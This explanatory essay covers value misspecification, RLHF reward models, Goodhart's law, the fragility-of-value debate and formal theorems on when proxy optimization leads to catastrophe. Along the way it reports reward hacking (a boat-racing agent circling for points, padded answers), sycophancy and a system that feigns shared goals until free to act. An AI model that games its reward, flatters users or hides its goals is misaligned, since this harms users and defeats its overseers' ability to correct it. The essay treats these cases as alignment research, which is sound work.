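# How value misspecification and preference-learning errors change long-run AI outcomes

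## From what people want to what an AI optimizes

Value misspecification is any difference between the objective an AI system optimizes and what the people concerned want. Developers cannot write human wishes down in full, so they give the system a substitute, such as a formula, a set of tests or a score based on human judgements. The substitute tends to work in the cases its designers had in mind. Research on misspecification mostly studies the other cases, particularly what happens when a very capable system pursues a slightly wrong objective for a long time. Researchers disagree about how bad this would be. Some hold that human value is fragile, meaning that a future optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones. Others expect small errors to cause small losses, or expect people to notice and correct the errors.

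In the theory, *true utility* is a function that scores outcomes by what the people concerned want. The *proxy* is the function that the system optimizes instead, whether a programmer wrote it or a learning method derived it from data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a setup that much of the formal work uses, with variations. A designer has preferences over outcomes. An agent receives a proxy that only approximates those preferences, learns how its environment works, and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. True utility determines how good the resulting outcome is, whatever its proxy score.

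Nobody has written down a true utility function, and there may be no such thing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people can hold values they cannot trade off on a single scale, and that they construct their preferences from reasons and values. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also doubt that even one person usually has a coherent utility function. The models assume one anyway, because without it there is no way to measure how much value an error loses. That assumption seems reasonable for the sake of clear results, but a theorem about lost value doesn't apply where people cannot rank the goods at stake.

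### A request for advice

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether she should lend most of her savings to her brother, who wants to open a restaurant. She wants a frank estimate of the odds. She also wants to have enough to live on in five years and still be on speaking terms with her brother. Her two-line message mentions none of these wishes.

Leaving things out in this way is called *omission*, and developers do it as much as users. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare it with the gaps in contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to bind the farmer if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield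 attribute faulty AI objectives to much the same causes, with unsolved learning problems in place of unverifiable facts, and they call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Good advice is harder to reward than good racing because its effects appear later, where the labeler can't see them. A labeler who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the user will get her money back. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI at first had contractors judge whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because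 it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It asked about narrower things instead, such as whether the output contained violent content.

An objective can also contain the right considerations with the *wrong weights*. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said was what they really cared about. An assistant that had learned the training priorities too well might help the woman draft a loan agreement when it should tell her that the restaurant will probably fail.

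Labelers' choices add *random noise*. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably came from haste, and some from real differences of opinion. The labelers also had to guess what users wanted, because they had not written the users' prompts themselves.

*Changing preferences* are a problem even when the data are perfect. The woman may care more about security once she has a child, and an assistant she talks to every day may change what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences cannot be the target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. They propose that developers aim instead at a normative ideal of what a good assistant does.

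### How a machine learns a proxy from choices

The standard way to turn human judgements into a proxy for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would score an output.
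3. They let the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first step and ranked outputs for the second. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert discusses it alongside newer methods that reward a model on tasks where a program can check the answer. This reward is still a proxy, because bad code can pass all its tests.

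To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present as the prevalent approach. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a frank answer to the woman's question scores 2 and a flattering one scores 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a labeler will pick the frank answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 3 would raise the probability to 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the predictions.

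The same arithmetic can be applied to the InstructGPT figure of 72.6% agreement between labelers. If two labelers choose independently under this model, and the difference in score is the same for every pair of answers, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a difference of about 1.6, with each labeler picking the higher-scoring answer about 84% of the time.

The formula describes a labeler who has sound preferences but sometimes picks the worse option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the general form, P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choosing c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better option. How often they pick one answer over another depends only on the product of β and the difference in expected utility. A careful labeler who sees a slight advantage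 and a careless one who sees a large advantage can therefore both choose the frank answer 73% of the time, and we can't tell them apart from those choices.

People also err in consistent directions, and a reward model based on the *wrong picture of how people choose* can learn those errors as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudgement of high and low probabilities, and the formula includes none of these. If labelers mistake length for thoroughness, the reward model will score long answers higher, and more data of the same kind will reinforce the mistake. This is a *preference-learning error*, meaning misspecification that arises because human choices, ratings or behaviour were noisy or biased, or because the method misinterpreted them. Kaufmann and colleagues point to another mismatch. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons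 between existing examples of behaviour, then use it to train a system that produces new ones.

### What a system does with the proxy

*Optimization power* is how strongly a system can push the world, or its own outputs, towards what its objective scores highest. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents it by a number k. At k = 0 the system leaves the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. As k rises the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit all the probability concentrates on outcomes that score close to the maximum. The Boltzmann optimizer, one rule with these properties, multiplies the starting probability of each outcome x by exp(k·g(x)), where g is the proxy, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same formula as for the noisy labeler, with k in place of β.

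Their worked example is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. True utility is 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because they collide. The proxy assigns the same values to the first three states but 1.0 to the collision. Applying the Boltzmann rule to these values, with all four states equally likely at the start, gives the figures below. *Regret* is the best achievable true utility, here 0.9, minus the true utility the system achieves.

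| Optimization power k | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower true utility. It begins immediately in this example, but in others true utility rises before it falls. The example shows only that a proxy can be right about three out of four states and still be disastrous, not how often training would produce such a proxy. A developer who checked the collision state would catch this error, but each additional switch doubles the number of states, so checking them all soon becomes impossible.

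In practice, developers limit optimization power. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, penalized InstructGPT during reinforcement learning for drifting from the model they started with, to reduce overoptimization of the reward model.

### Bad advice from other causes

If the assistant gets the interest on the loan wrong because it lacks skill, a more capable system would not make the mistake. But if the objective is wrong, greater capability can make the outcome worse. Under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues study, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from extraordinary competence.

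A system can also learn goals that differ from its training objective. Maier and colleagues use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the common belief that a trained model satisfies its objective. They argue that this assumption almost surely fails in practice, because the network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are a finite sample, and training stops short of the best fit. The finite sample matters most for goals, because many different rules fit the same examples. A vision model that has seen insects mainly among leaves may associate the leaves with the label "insect". Similarly, an assistant could learn to agree with its users if the users in its training data were usually right. Researchers often call a wrong objective *outer misalignment* and use *inner misalignment* for the gap between a correct objective and what the model learned.

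In principle, the reward model's score for a bad answer helps locate the fault. If the reward model scores a flattering answer above a frank one, the objective is wrong. If it scores the flattering answer lower and the assistant gives it anyway, either the assistant lacks skill or something went wrong in training.

Most formal models of misspecification assume that the system pursues the proxy. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, define their agent as a proxy maximizer. Maier and colleagues object to this assumption, but they don't mean the objection as reassurance. They apply the same reasoning about strong optimization to a goal that a system picked up by accident, since that goal is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Still, their objection limits what the theorems can predict about actual assistants, because an assistant that follows its proxy inconsistently may never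 reach the extreme outcomes on which results about perfect maximizers depend.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

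- **Regressional:** whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, like a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- **Extremal:** optimization pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, so that an assistant which improves by sounding a little more confident becomes dangerous when it sounds certain of everything.
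- **Causal:** an intervention raises the proxy without raising the goal, as when a system pads its answers because informative answers tend to be long, a case that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the British reward for dead ones.

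These mechanisms do very different amounts of damage, and the underlying dispute is about when a small error stays small. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, then among the top-scoring options a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value. Two proxies can therefore look equally accurate on everyday requests for advice but lead to very different outcomes under strong optimization.

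Maier and colleagues add that nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy in advance, because doing so would require the function that nobody can write down. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose systems. This claim goes beyond the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions and do not establish which family describes an actual assistant's errors.

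## The claim that slightly wrong values ruin the future

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument that value is fragile. He claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He supported this with thought experiments in which the goals are nearly right but leave out one thing.

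Suppose an AI system has a complete account of what people value, except that it omits boredom. It works out the best experience a person could have and replays it forever. A system that accounted for boredom but not consciousness might fill the galaxies with busy, varied societies in which nobody feels anything. If a system omitted contact with reality, people might spend eternity in experience machines, enjoying wonderful simulated lives. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

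Yudkowsky's examples treat the value of a future as more like a product of different goods than a sum, so losing one good entirely leaves no value. If value were instead the sum of ten equally important goods, losing one would remove a tenth of the total. The product view is easy to accept for consciousness, since it's hard to see who would benefit from a future in which nobody feels anything. The other two cases are more controversial. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, reports that various friends of his are content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, giving these friends the future they accept would destroy nearly all value.

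Goals compete for resources, which is the usual reason given for doubting that a good missing from a system's values would arise anyway as a by-product of something else. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. Similarly, a system that places no value on conscious beings could use the matter and energy that keep them alive for something else.

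### Why good proxies fail at the extremes

Yudkowsky has also made the claim about subtler errors. He imagines an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and predicts that the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly if someone began to mutate the description. The thought experiments about omission don't establish this, because a mutated description might still mention everything that matters. The support comes instead from the general observation that two measures that rise together across ordinary cases usually peak in different places. People in this debate tend to describe this by saying "the tails come apart".

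On its own, this observation implies only a modest loss. Suppose a million people apply for a job, and the employer hires the top scorer on a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with ability. If both scores and ability follow a normal distribution, the most able applicant will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. The top scorer will probably be someone else, with an expected ability of about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4 standard deviations above average. The employer therefore loses around 10% of the possible gain.

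The loss is near-total only if the proxy stops correlating with true utility. Carlsmith sets out an argument for this based on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Two utility functions may agree well over the limited range of options people have had so far, yet be unrelated over the much larger range that an extreme optimizer searches. If so, the highest possible proxy score is no evidence of an option's true utility, and we should expect that option to be about as good as one picked at random. Most people would see no value in a random arrangement of the galaxies' matter, so they would see none in the optimized future either.

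Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The essay's best illustration, from the blogger Scott Alexander, concerns human ethics. Nearly all moral systems condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity, partly because people designed the systems to fit such cases. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality recommends spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise. Agreement on familiar cases can therefore hide enormous disagreement elsewhere. The example is weaker evidence about small errors, because utilitarianism and religion start from very different principles.

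Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system would not necessarily notice that its values had gone wrong, because experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong values. A system that overestimates the strength of a bridge can learn of its error when the bridge falls down, but nothing similar happens if it misjudges the importance of boredom, provided that its behaviour scored well on the cases in its training.

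### Whether people's values are fragile to one another

The argument applies to any two agents A and B, whether human or machine, whose values would still differ slightly after each had thought them through (their "values on reflection"). The claim is that a future optimized intensely for A's values will, by default, be worth little by B's.

Carlsmith explores at length the uncomfortable consequences of this argument when A and B are both people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. Negative utilitarians care about preventing suffering, so their ideal future may contain nobody. The two groups have similar brains and upbringings, and often read the same blogs, but each would be appalled by the other's ideal future. Even classical utilitarians might split over slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. Someone who took the argument seriously enough would trust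 nobody else with the future, and would have to worry that reading a book might slightly change their own values.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. One way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that people would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Anyone who believes that slight differences in values ruin the future must therefore explain why the differences between people wouldn't ruin it, or accept that they would.

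The general claim is false for some pairs of values. A person who only wants at least one paperclip to exist will be happy in a universe of paperclips, and a person who cares only about avoiding suffering might be satisfied with any lifeless universe. If A cares a little about B's wishes, and B can get most of what B wants from a single galaxy, B may also do very well in a future that A controls. The argument is strongest when an agent can always satisfy its values better with more resources and doesn't care about anyone else's values.

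### Grace's objection

Katja Grace starts from the same fact about human disagreement but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Since people would probably still disagree after reflection, "human values" must be a region and not a single point. Even one person might end up in different parts of it, depending on arbitrary details of how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell inside the region, we should expect a future it controlled to be no worse than one controlled by some other human. Grace acknowledges that this could still be a huge loss by our own standards, but then we should worry about other people as well as AI.

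On this view, the claim depends on how far a system's values will be from human ones and how far is too far, so it isn't enough to show that developers can't align the system perfectly. Grace expects the distance to be small when a system learns its values from a lot of data. People also learn many of their values from examples, and developers could probably make machine learning more accurate than human learning.

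Grace also objects that the thought experiments set one component of value to zero, which we would not usually call a slight change. By the same standard, human faces would be fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks right. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but when Grace looked at faces from a trained image generator, almost none had anything obviously wrong with their shape, although one was made of neon green goo. Similarly, a person who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from enormous numbers of examples probably wouldn't.

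The distinction matters even if goods combine as a product. With ten goods, a zero for any one of them makes the total value zero. If the system achieves 99% of the ideal level of each good, the total is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% of the best possible value. Grace doesn't know of any slight error that would be an absolute disaster, and asks whether we should really fear a system that values satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy than it should".

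This optimism would not apply, however, if training produced a system with quite different goals that pretended to share ours until it was free to act, a possibility Grace mentions. The system's values could then be almost any distance from human values, and we could learn very little about that distance from its good behaviour in training.

### What counts as a small error

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, responded to an earlier version of Grace's argument by questioning the terms of the debate. He treats fragility as a measure of how much the worth of the outcome changes when the values that steer the future change. That depends on which changes are considered and on what sort of system acts on the values. The same flawed description of human values might be disastrous if a superintelligent maximizer pursued it, but fairly harmless if the system optimized only mildly. People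 can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile because they picture different systems, even if they agree about values.

Grace's faces illustrate why the kind of optimization matters. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximizer would search for the image that scores highest as a face. When researchers search without other constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns. A network can be reliable on normal photographs and still give its highest score to something no person would recognize.

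Turner also argues that different measures of an error's size can rank the same errors in opposite orders. The railway junction from Cross and colleagues is a small example that shows this. Its four states have true utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the collision, 0. The table compares three proxies, with scores for the states in that order. The second proxy comes from Cross and colleagues, and the first and third are additional examples. The last two columns give the expected true utility under the Boltzmann rule when all four states are equally likely at the start.

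| Proxy | Scores | States scored wrongly | Average error | Largest error | True utility at k = 10 | True utility at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly off everywhere | 0.78, 0.82, 0.50, 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Wrong about the collision | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

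All three proxies start from an expected true utility of 0.50. An optimizer with the correct values would reach 0.87 at k = 10 and 0.90 at k = 100. The size of a proxy's largest error is a much better guide to the outcome than the number of states it gets wrong. By that count, the harmless proxy looks as bad as the reversed one, and the proxy that is wrong only about the collision looks best. The harmless proxy does lead to some overoptimization, with true utility falling from 0.77 to 0.70 as the system gets more powerful, but it can't fall much further.

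There is a simple proof of this. Suppose the proxy g is within ε of true utility f in every state. Let x* be the best state and let y be the state with the highest proxy score. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε.

So a perfect maximizer of the proxy loses at most 2ε. In the table, ε is 0.12, which allows a regret of up to 0.24, and the actual regret approaches 0.20. If the claim of fragility is about errors that are small *everywhere*, it is false. The outcome then depends on whether developers can achieve that accuracy in every state, including states that nobody has thought of. They can't confirm it by testing a sample of states, because a large error might lie in a state they didn't test.

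The reversed proxy is an extreme example of how a small change in code can be a large error in values. Adding a minus sign to an objective f is about as small an edit as a programmer can make, but it produces the worst possible target, because a system that maximizes −f is minimizing f. Such a system would pursue the outcomes people most want to avoid, whereas a system with a random goal might just ignore what they care about.

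OpenAI had an accident of this kind in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 on human preferences. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty that kept the model close to its original way of writing, so the text remained fluent. OpenAI had told its labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

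The damage here was a wasted training run, and anyone who read a few outputs could see that something had gone wrong. A reversed sign is less worrying in one respect than the proxy that is wrong only about the collision, because a developer would notice the reversal in almost any state but would have to check one particular state to find the proxy's error.

### A formal test of fragility

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy must be before we can rule out disaster. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f, then deploy the agent and let it optimize the world with increasing power. The tests are idealized because they guarantee a certain level of agreement between g and f across all possible states, which no real evaluation could do.

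Their definition of an optimizer covers many systems besides the Boltzmann rule. Any rule qualifies if it changes nothing at k = 0, never lowers the expected value of g as k rises, and meets two conditions as k goes to infinity. The probability of exceeding any given level below g's maximum must go to 1, and the expected value of g must approach its maximum. If values have no upper limit, a system can meet the second condition without the first by nearly always producing worthless states while taking a tiny chance on ever more valuable ones. For bounded values, which all the theorems assume, either condition implies the other. The definition doesn't specify how the system gets its results, so one that jumps straight to a top-scoring state as soon as k exceeds zero also qualifies.

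A proxy is *catastrophic* in this model if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k goes to infinity, for every optimizer and every starting distribution. Cross and colleagues also define a weaker condition, in which a proxy is η-catastrophic if expected human value always ends up at or below a chosen threshold η. Both definitions are demanding, because a proxy that has this effect under most optimizers but not all doesn't count.

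Suppose the world has a finite number |X| of possible states, and people assign each a value between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if it disagrees with human values in at most a fraction β of the states. If no state has a human value of 1 and people don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|. When β is lower than 1/|X|, the test allows no disagreement, so only human values themselves can pass. When β is at least 1/|X|, a proxy can pass if it matches human values everywhere except in one of the worst states, where its value is 1. Every optimizer of that proxy ends up in that state.

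The railway example has four states, so a test that allows one mistake in four will let through the proxy that favours a collision. At k = 100, this proxy reduces expected human value to about 0.00004. A railway with 20 two-way switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and the test must rule out a mistake in any of them. Checking one state per second would take 12 days with 20 switches and about 35,000 years with 40.

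A system that picks at random would hardly ever land on the one bad state in a million, but optimization overcomes those odds surprisingly quickly. Suppose the collision state scores 1.0 and all the others score 0.9, which is the hardest case if no other state can score above 0.9. Under the Boltzmann rule, with equal starting probabilities, the collision state is exp(0.1k) times as likely as any other state. It becomes more likely than all the others combined once exp(0.1k) passes about a million, at k ≈ 139. With 40 switches, there are about a million times as many states, but the optimization power needed only doubles, to k ≈ 277.

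People are harder to harm in this way if they consider many states perfect. If human values take at least three different levels and some states have a value of 1, the threshold rises to

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|.

A catastrophic proxy has to score every perfect state below 1, because any perfect state it scored at 1 would tie for its highest score, and at least one optimizer would end up there. It also has to score at least one worst state too high. If a tenth of all states were perfect, a test that allowed errors in 5% of states would therefore exclude every catastrophic proxy.

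That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if *every* optimizer fails with it. In a world with 1,000 perfect states, a proxy could score all of them correctly but also give a score of 1 to a single worst state. The Boltzmann optimizer, again with equal starting probabilities, would eventually choose the worst state about once in 1,000 times. Another optimizer might go straight to it. The proxy isn't catastrophic by the definition, though we might not want to deploy it. Still, the theorem fits the earlier point about people who are easy to satisfy, since the more states they are happy with, the less precisely anyone has to specify what they want.

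**Continuous worlds.** The second theorem concerns worlds that can vary smoothly, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human values and the proxy are both continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. The proxy now passes the test if, for a state sampled from some probability density, the chance that the two functions differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small α and β are and whatever people's values are.

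The construction makes the proxy by adding a thin spike to the human value function at a point where human value is zero. The spike covers so little of the space that the test rarely samples it. But it is the proxy's highest point, so a strong enough optimizer will find it.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let human value be f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and let the test use α = 0.02, β = 0.001 and uniform sampling. The proxy equals 0.99x except near x = 0, where it falls linearly from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.0004, then rises to rejoin 0.99x at x = 0.0005. The two functions differ by more than 0.02 on less than 0.04% of the range, so the proxy passes easily. An evaluator who checked 1,000 random points would miss the spike near x = 0 about two times in three. Yet the proxy is highest at x = 0, where human value is lowest.

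Applying the Boltzmann rule to this proxy from a uniform start gives approximately the following results:

| Optimization power k | Expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 0.001 |

A developer who increased the system's power step by step would see excellent results for a long time. The results collapse only when the system is strong enough that the spike's slightly higher score outweighs its tiny width. Until then, the nearly correct learned proxy produces nearly the best outcome, as Grace would expect.

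The theorem doesn't depend on uniform sampling. It still holds if researchers concentrate the tests near the worst states, as long as they sample from a density. They could do better if they knew the single worst state and tested that exact point. This would exclude proxies that drive human value to zero, but for any threshold above zero, some remaining proxies would still push human value to that level or lower.

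Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe their own spiky construction as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. Grace could therefore still be right about the systems that developers actually train. But the theorems rule out a guarantee based only on how often a proxy agrees with human values, even if the rate of agreement is extremely high. Another theorem in the paper covers proxies that include everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates.

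We would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce to say how likely a catastrophe is. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. This prior would presumably penalise an isolated spike, because the description has to include the spike's location. It would penalise a reversed sign less, because that adds only one symbol. But the length of a description depends on the language used, and Cross and colleagues point out that the right choice of language can make the probability of any given proxy as high or as low as we like. We would need to know which language corresponds to the way real networks learn, and nobody has worked that out.

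## Objectives that omit or misweigh what people care about

Leaving something out of an objective is a far more common mistake than writing one that peaks sharply at the worst possible state. Developers make it whenever they reward only what they can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when such an omission leaves people worse off than if they had never switched the system on.

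### A world with limited resources

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each *attribute* that people care about. True utility U is a continuous function that rises when any attribute rises and the others stay fixed. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a constraint function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

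The designer gives the AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, leaving the others *unmentioned*. The system then gradually changes the world to increase the proxy, always staying within the constraint. The proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue plus engagement. The platform starts with a chronological or random feed, which is good for diversity and well-being.

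Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, while diversity and well-being both start at 7. These starting values are an illustration, but the formulas are those of the paper. If the system shifts resources evenly from the unmentioned pair to the rewarded pair, it passes through the following states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
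| 1.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 16.0 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.0 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.00 | 18.6 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped. Revenue is so low that giving up one unit of diversity raises it by several units. By the end this exchange rate has reversed, and the last step adds 0.14 to the proxy but lowers true utility by 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation shows the same rise and fall, and true utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

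### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Their Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound.

To see why, suppose the final state still contained more than the minimum of diversity. The proxy doesn't depend on diversity, so reducing it a little would free some resources without changing the proxy. The system could then use those resources to increase revenue, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy wasn't yet at its maximum, and the system wouldn't have stopped there.

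Diversity and revenue only have to use the same resources for this to happen, like the red things and the cubes in Grace's example. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the proof never uses the assumption that true utility rises with every attribute. It therefore covers a designer who cares only about x but rewards y because the two have tended to go together. If x and y compete for resources, a system that maximizes y will drive x to its minimum, however well they were correlated before.

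Theorem 1 doesn't determine how bad the final state is. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being fall to zero, but people's utility is still 14.1 out of a possible 20. Zero is effectively the lower bound because the square of a negative amount is positive, so reducing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which *every* incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. For every utility level u, the set of states that the constraint allows (ignoring the lower bounds) and that have a true utility of at least u must be *compact*. In a space of attributes, a set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if someone keeps pushing the world in one direction, the result must eventually become impossible or undesirable.

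If this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility to u or below, however low u is set, provided that the lower bound of an attribute the proxy omits is below some number B. The value of B may depend on the proxy, the attribute and u.

The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, so among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower the unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy score above that of any state with utility of at least u. A system that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up with utility below u, unless the lower bound prevents this trade.

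Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the true utility that one more unit of resources would buy if the system spent it on that attribute. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of revenue is 0.5 when revenue is 1 and about 0.07 when revenue is 7. The set is compact if three things are true:

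- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
- the cost of a further unit of any attribute never drops below some fixed positive amount.

Neth gives an example in which the condition fails and the omission is harmless. True utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which people value twice as much, however far the trade goes. The state with the highest proxy score is therefore also the best state for people, wherever the lower bounds are. Theorem 2 doesn't imply that all proxies are harmless in such a world. If the proxy were x, the system would keep giving up y to gain x, which people value half as much.

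### Neth's objections

Neth accepts both theorems but doubts that compactness explains why optimizing a proxy goes wrong. In Neth's main example, true utility is x + y, where x and y are perhaps happiness and beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Neither attribute can be negative, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest at x = y ≈ 3.32, where it is about 6.64. The proxy is highest at y = 0, where 2ˣ can reach 19 and x is about 4.25.

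True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The same proxy in the same world therefore harms people who start out fairly well off and helps those who start out worse off. When x and y start out equal, the dividing line is about 2.12 each.

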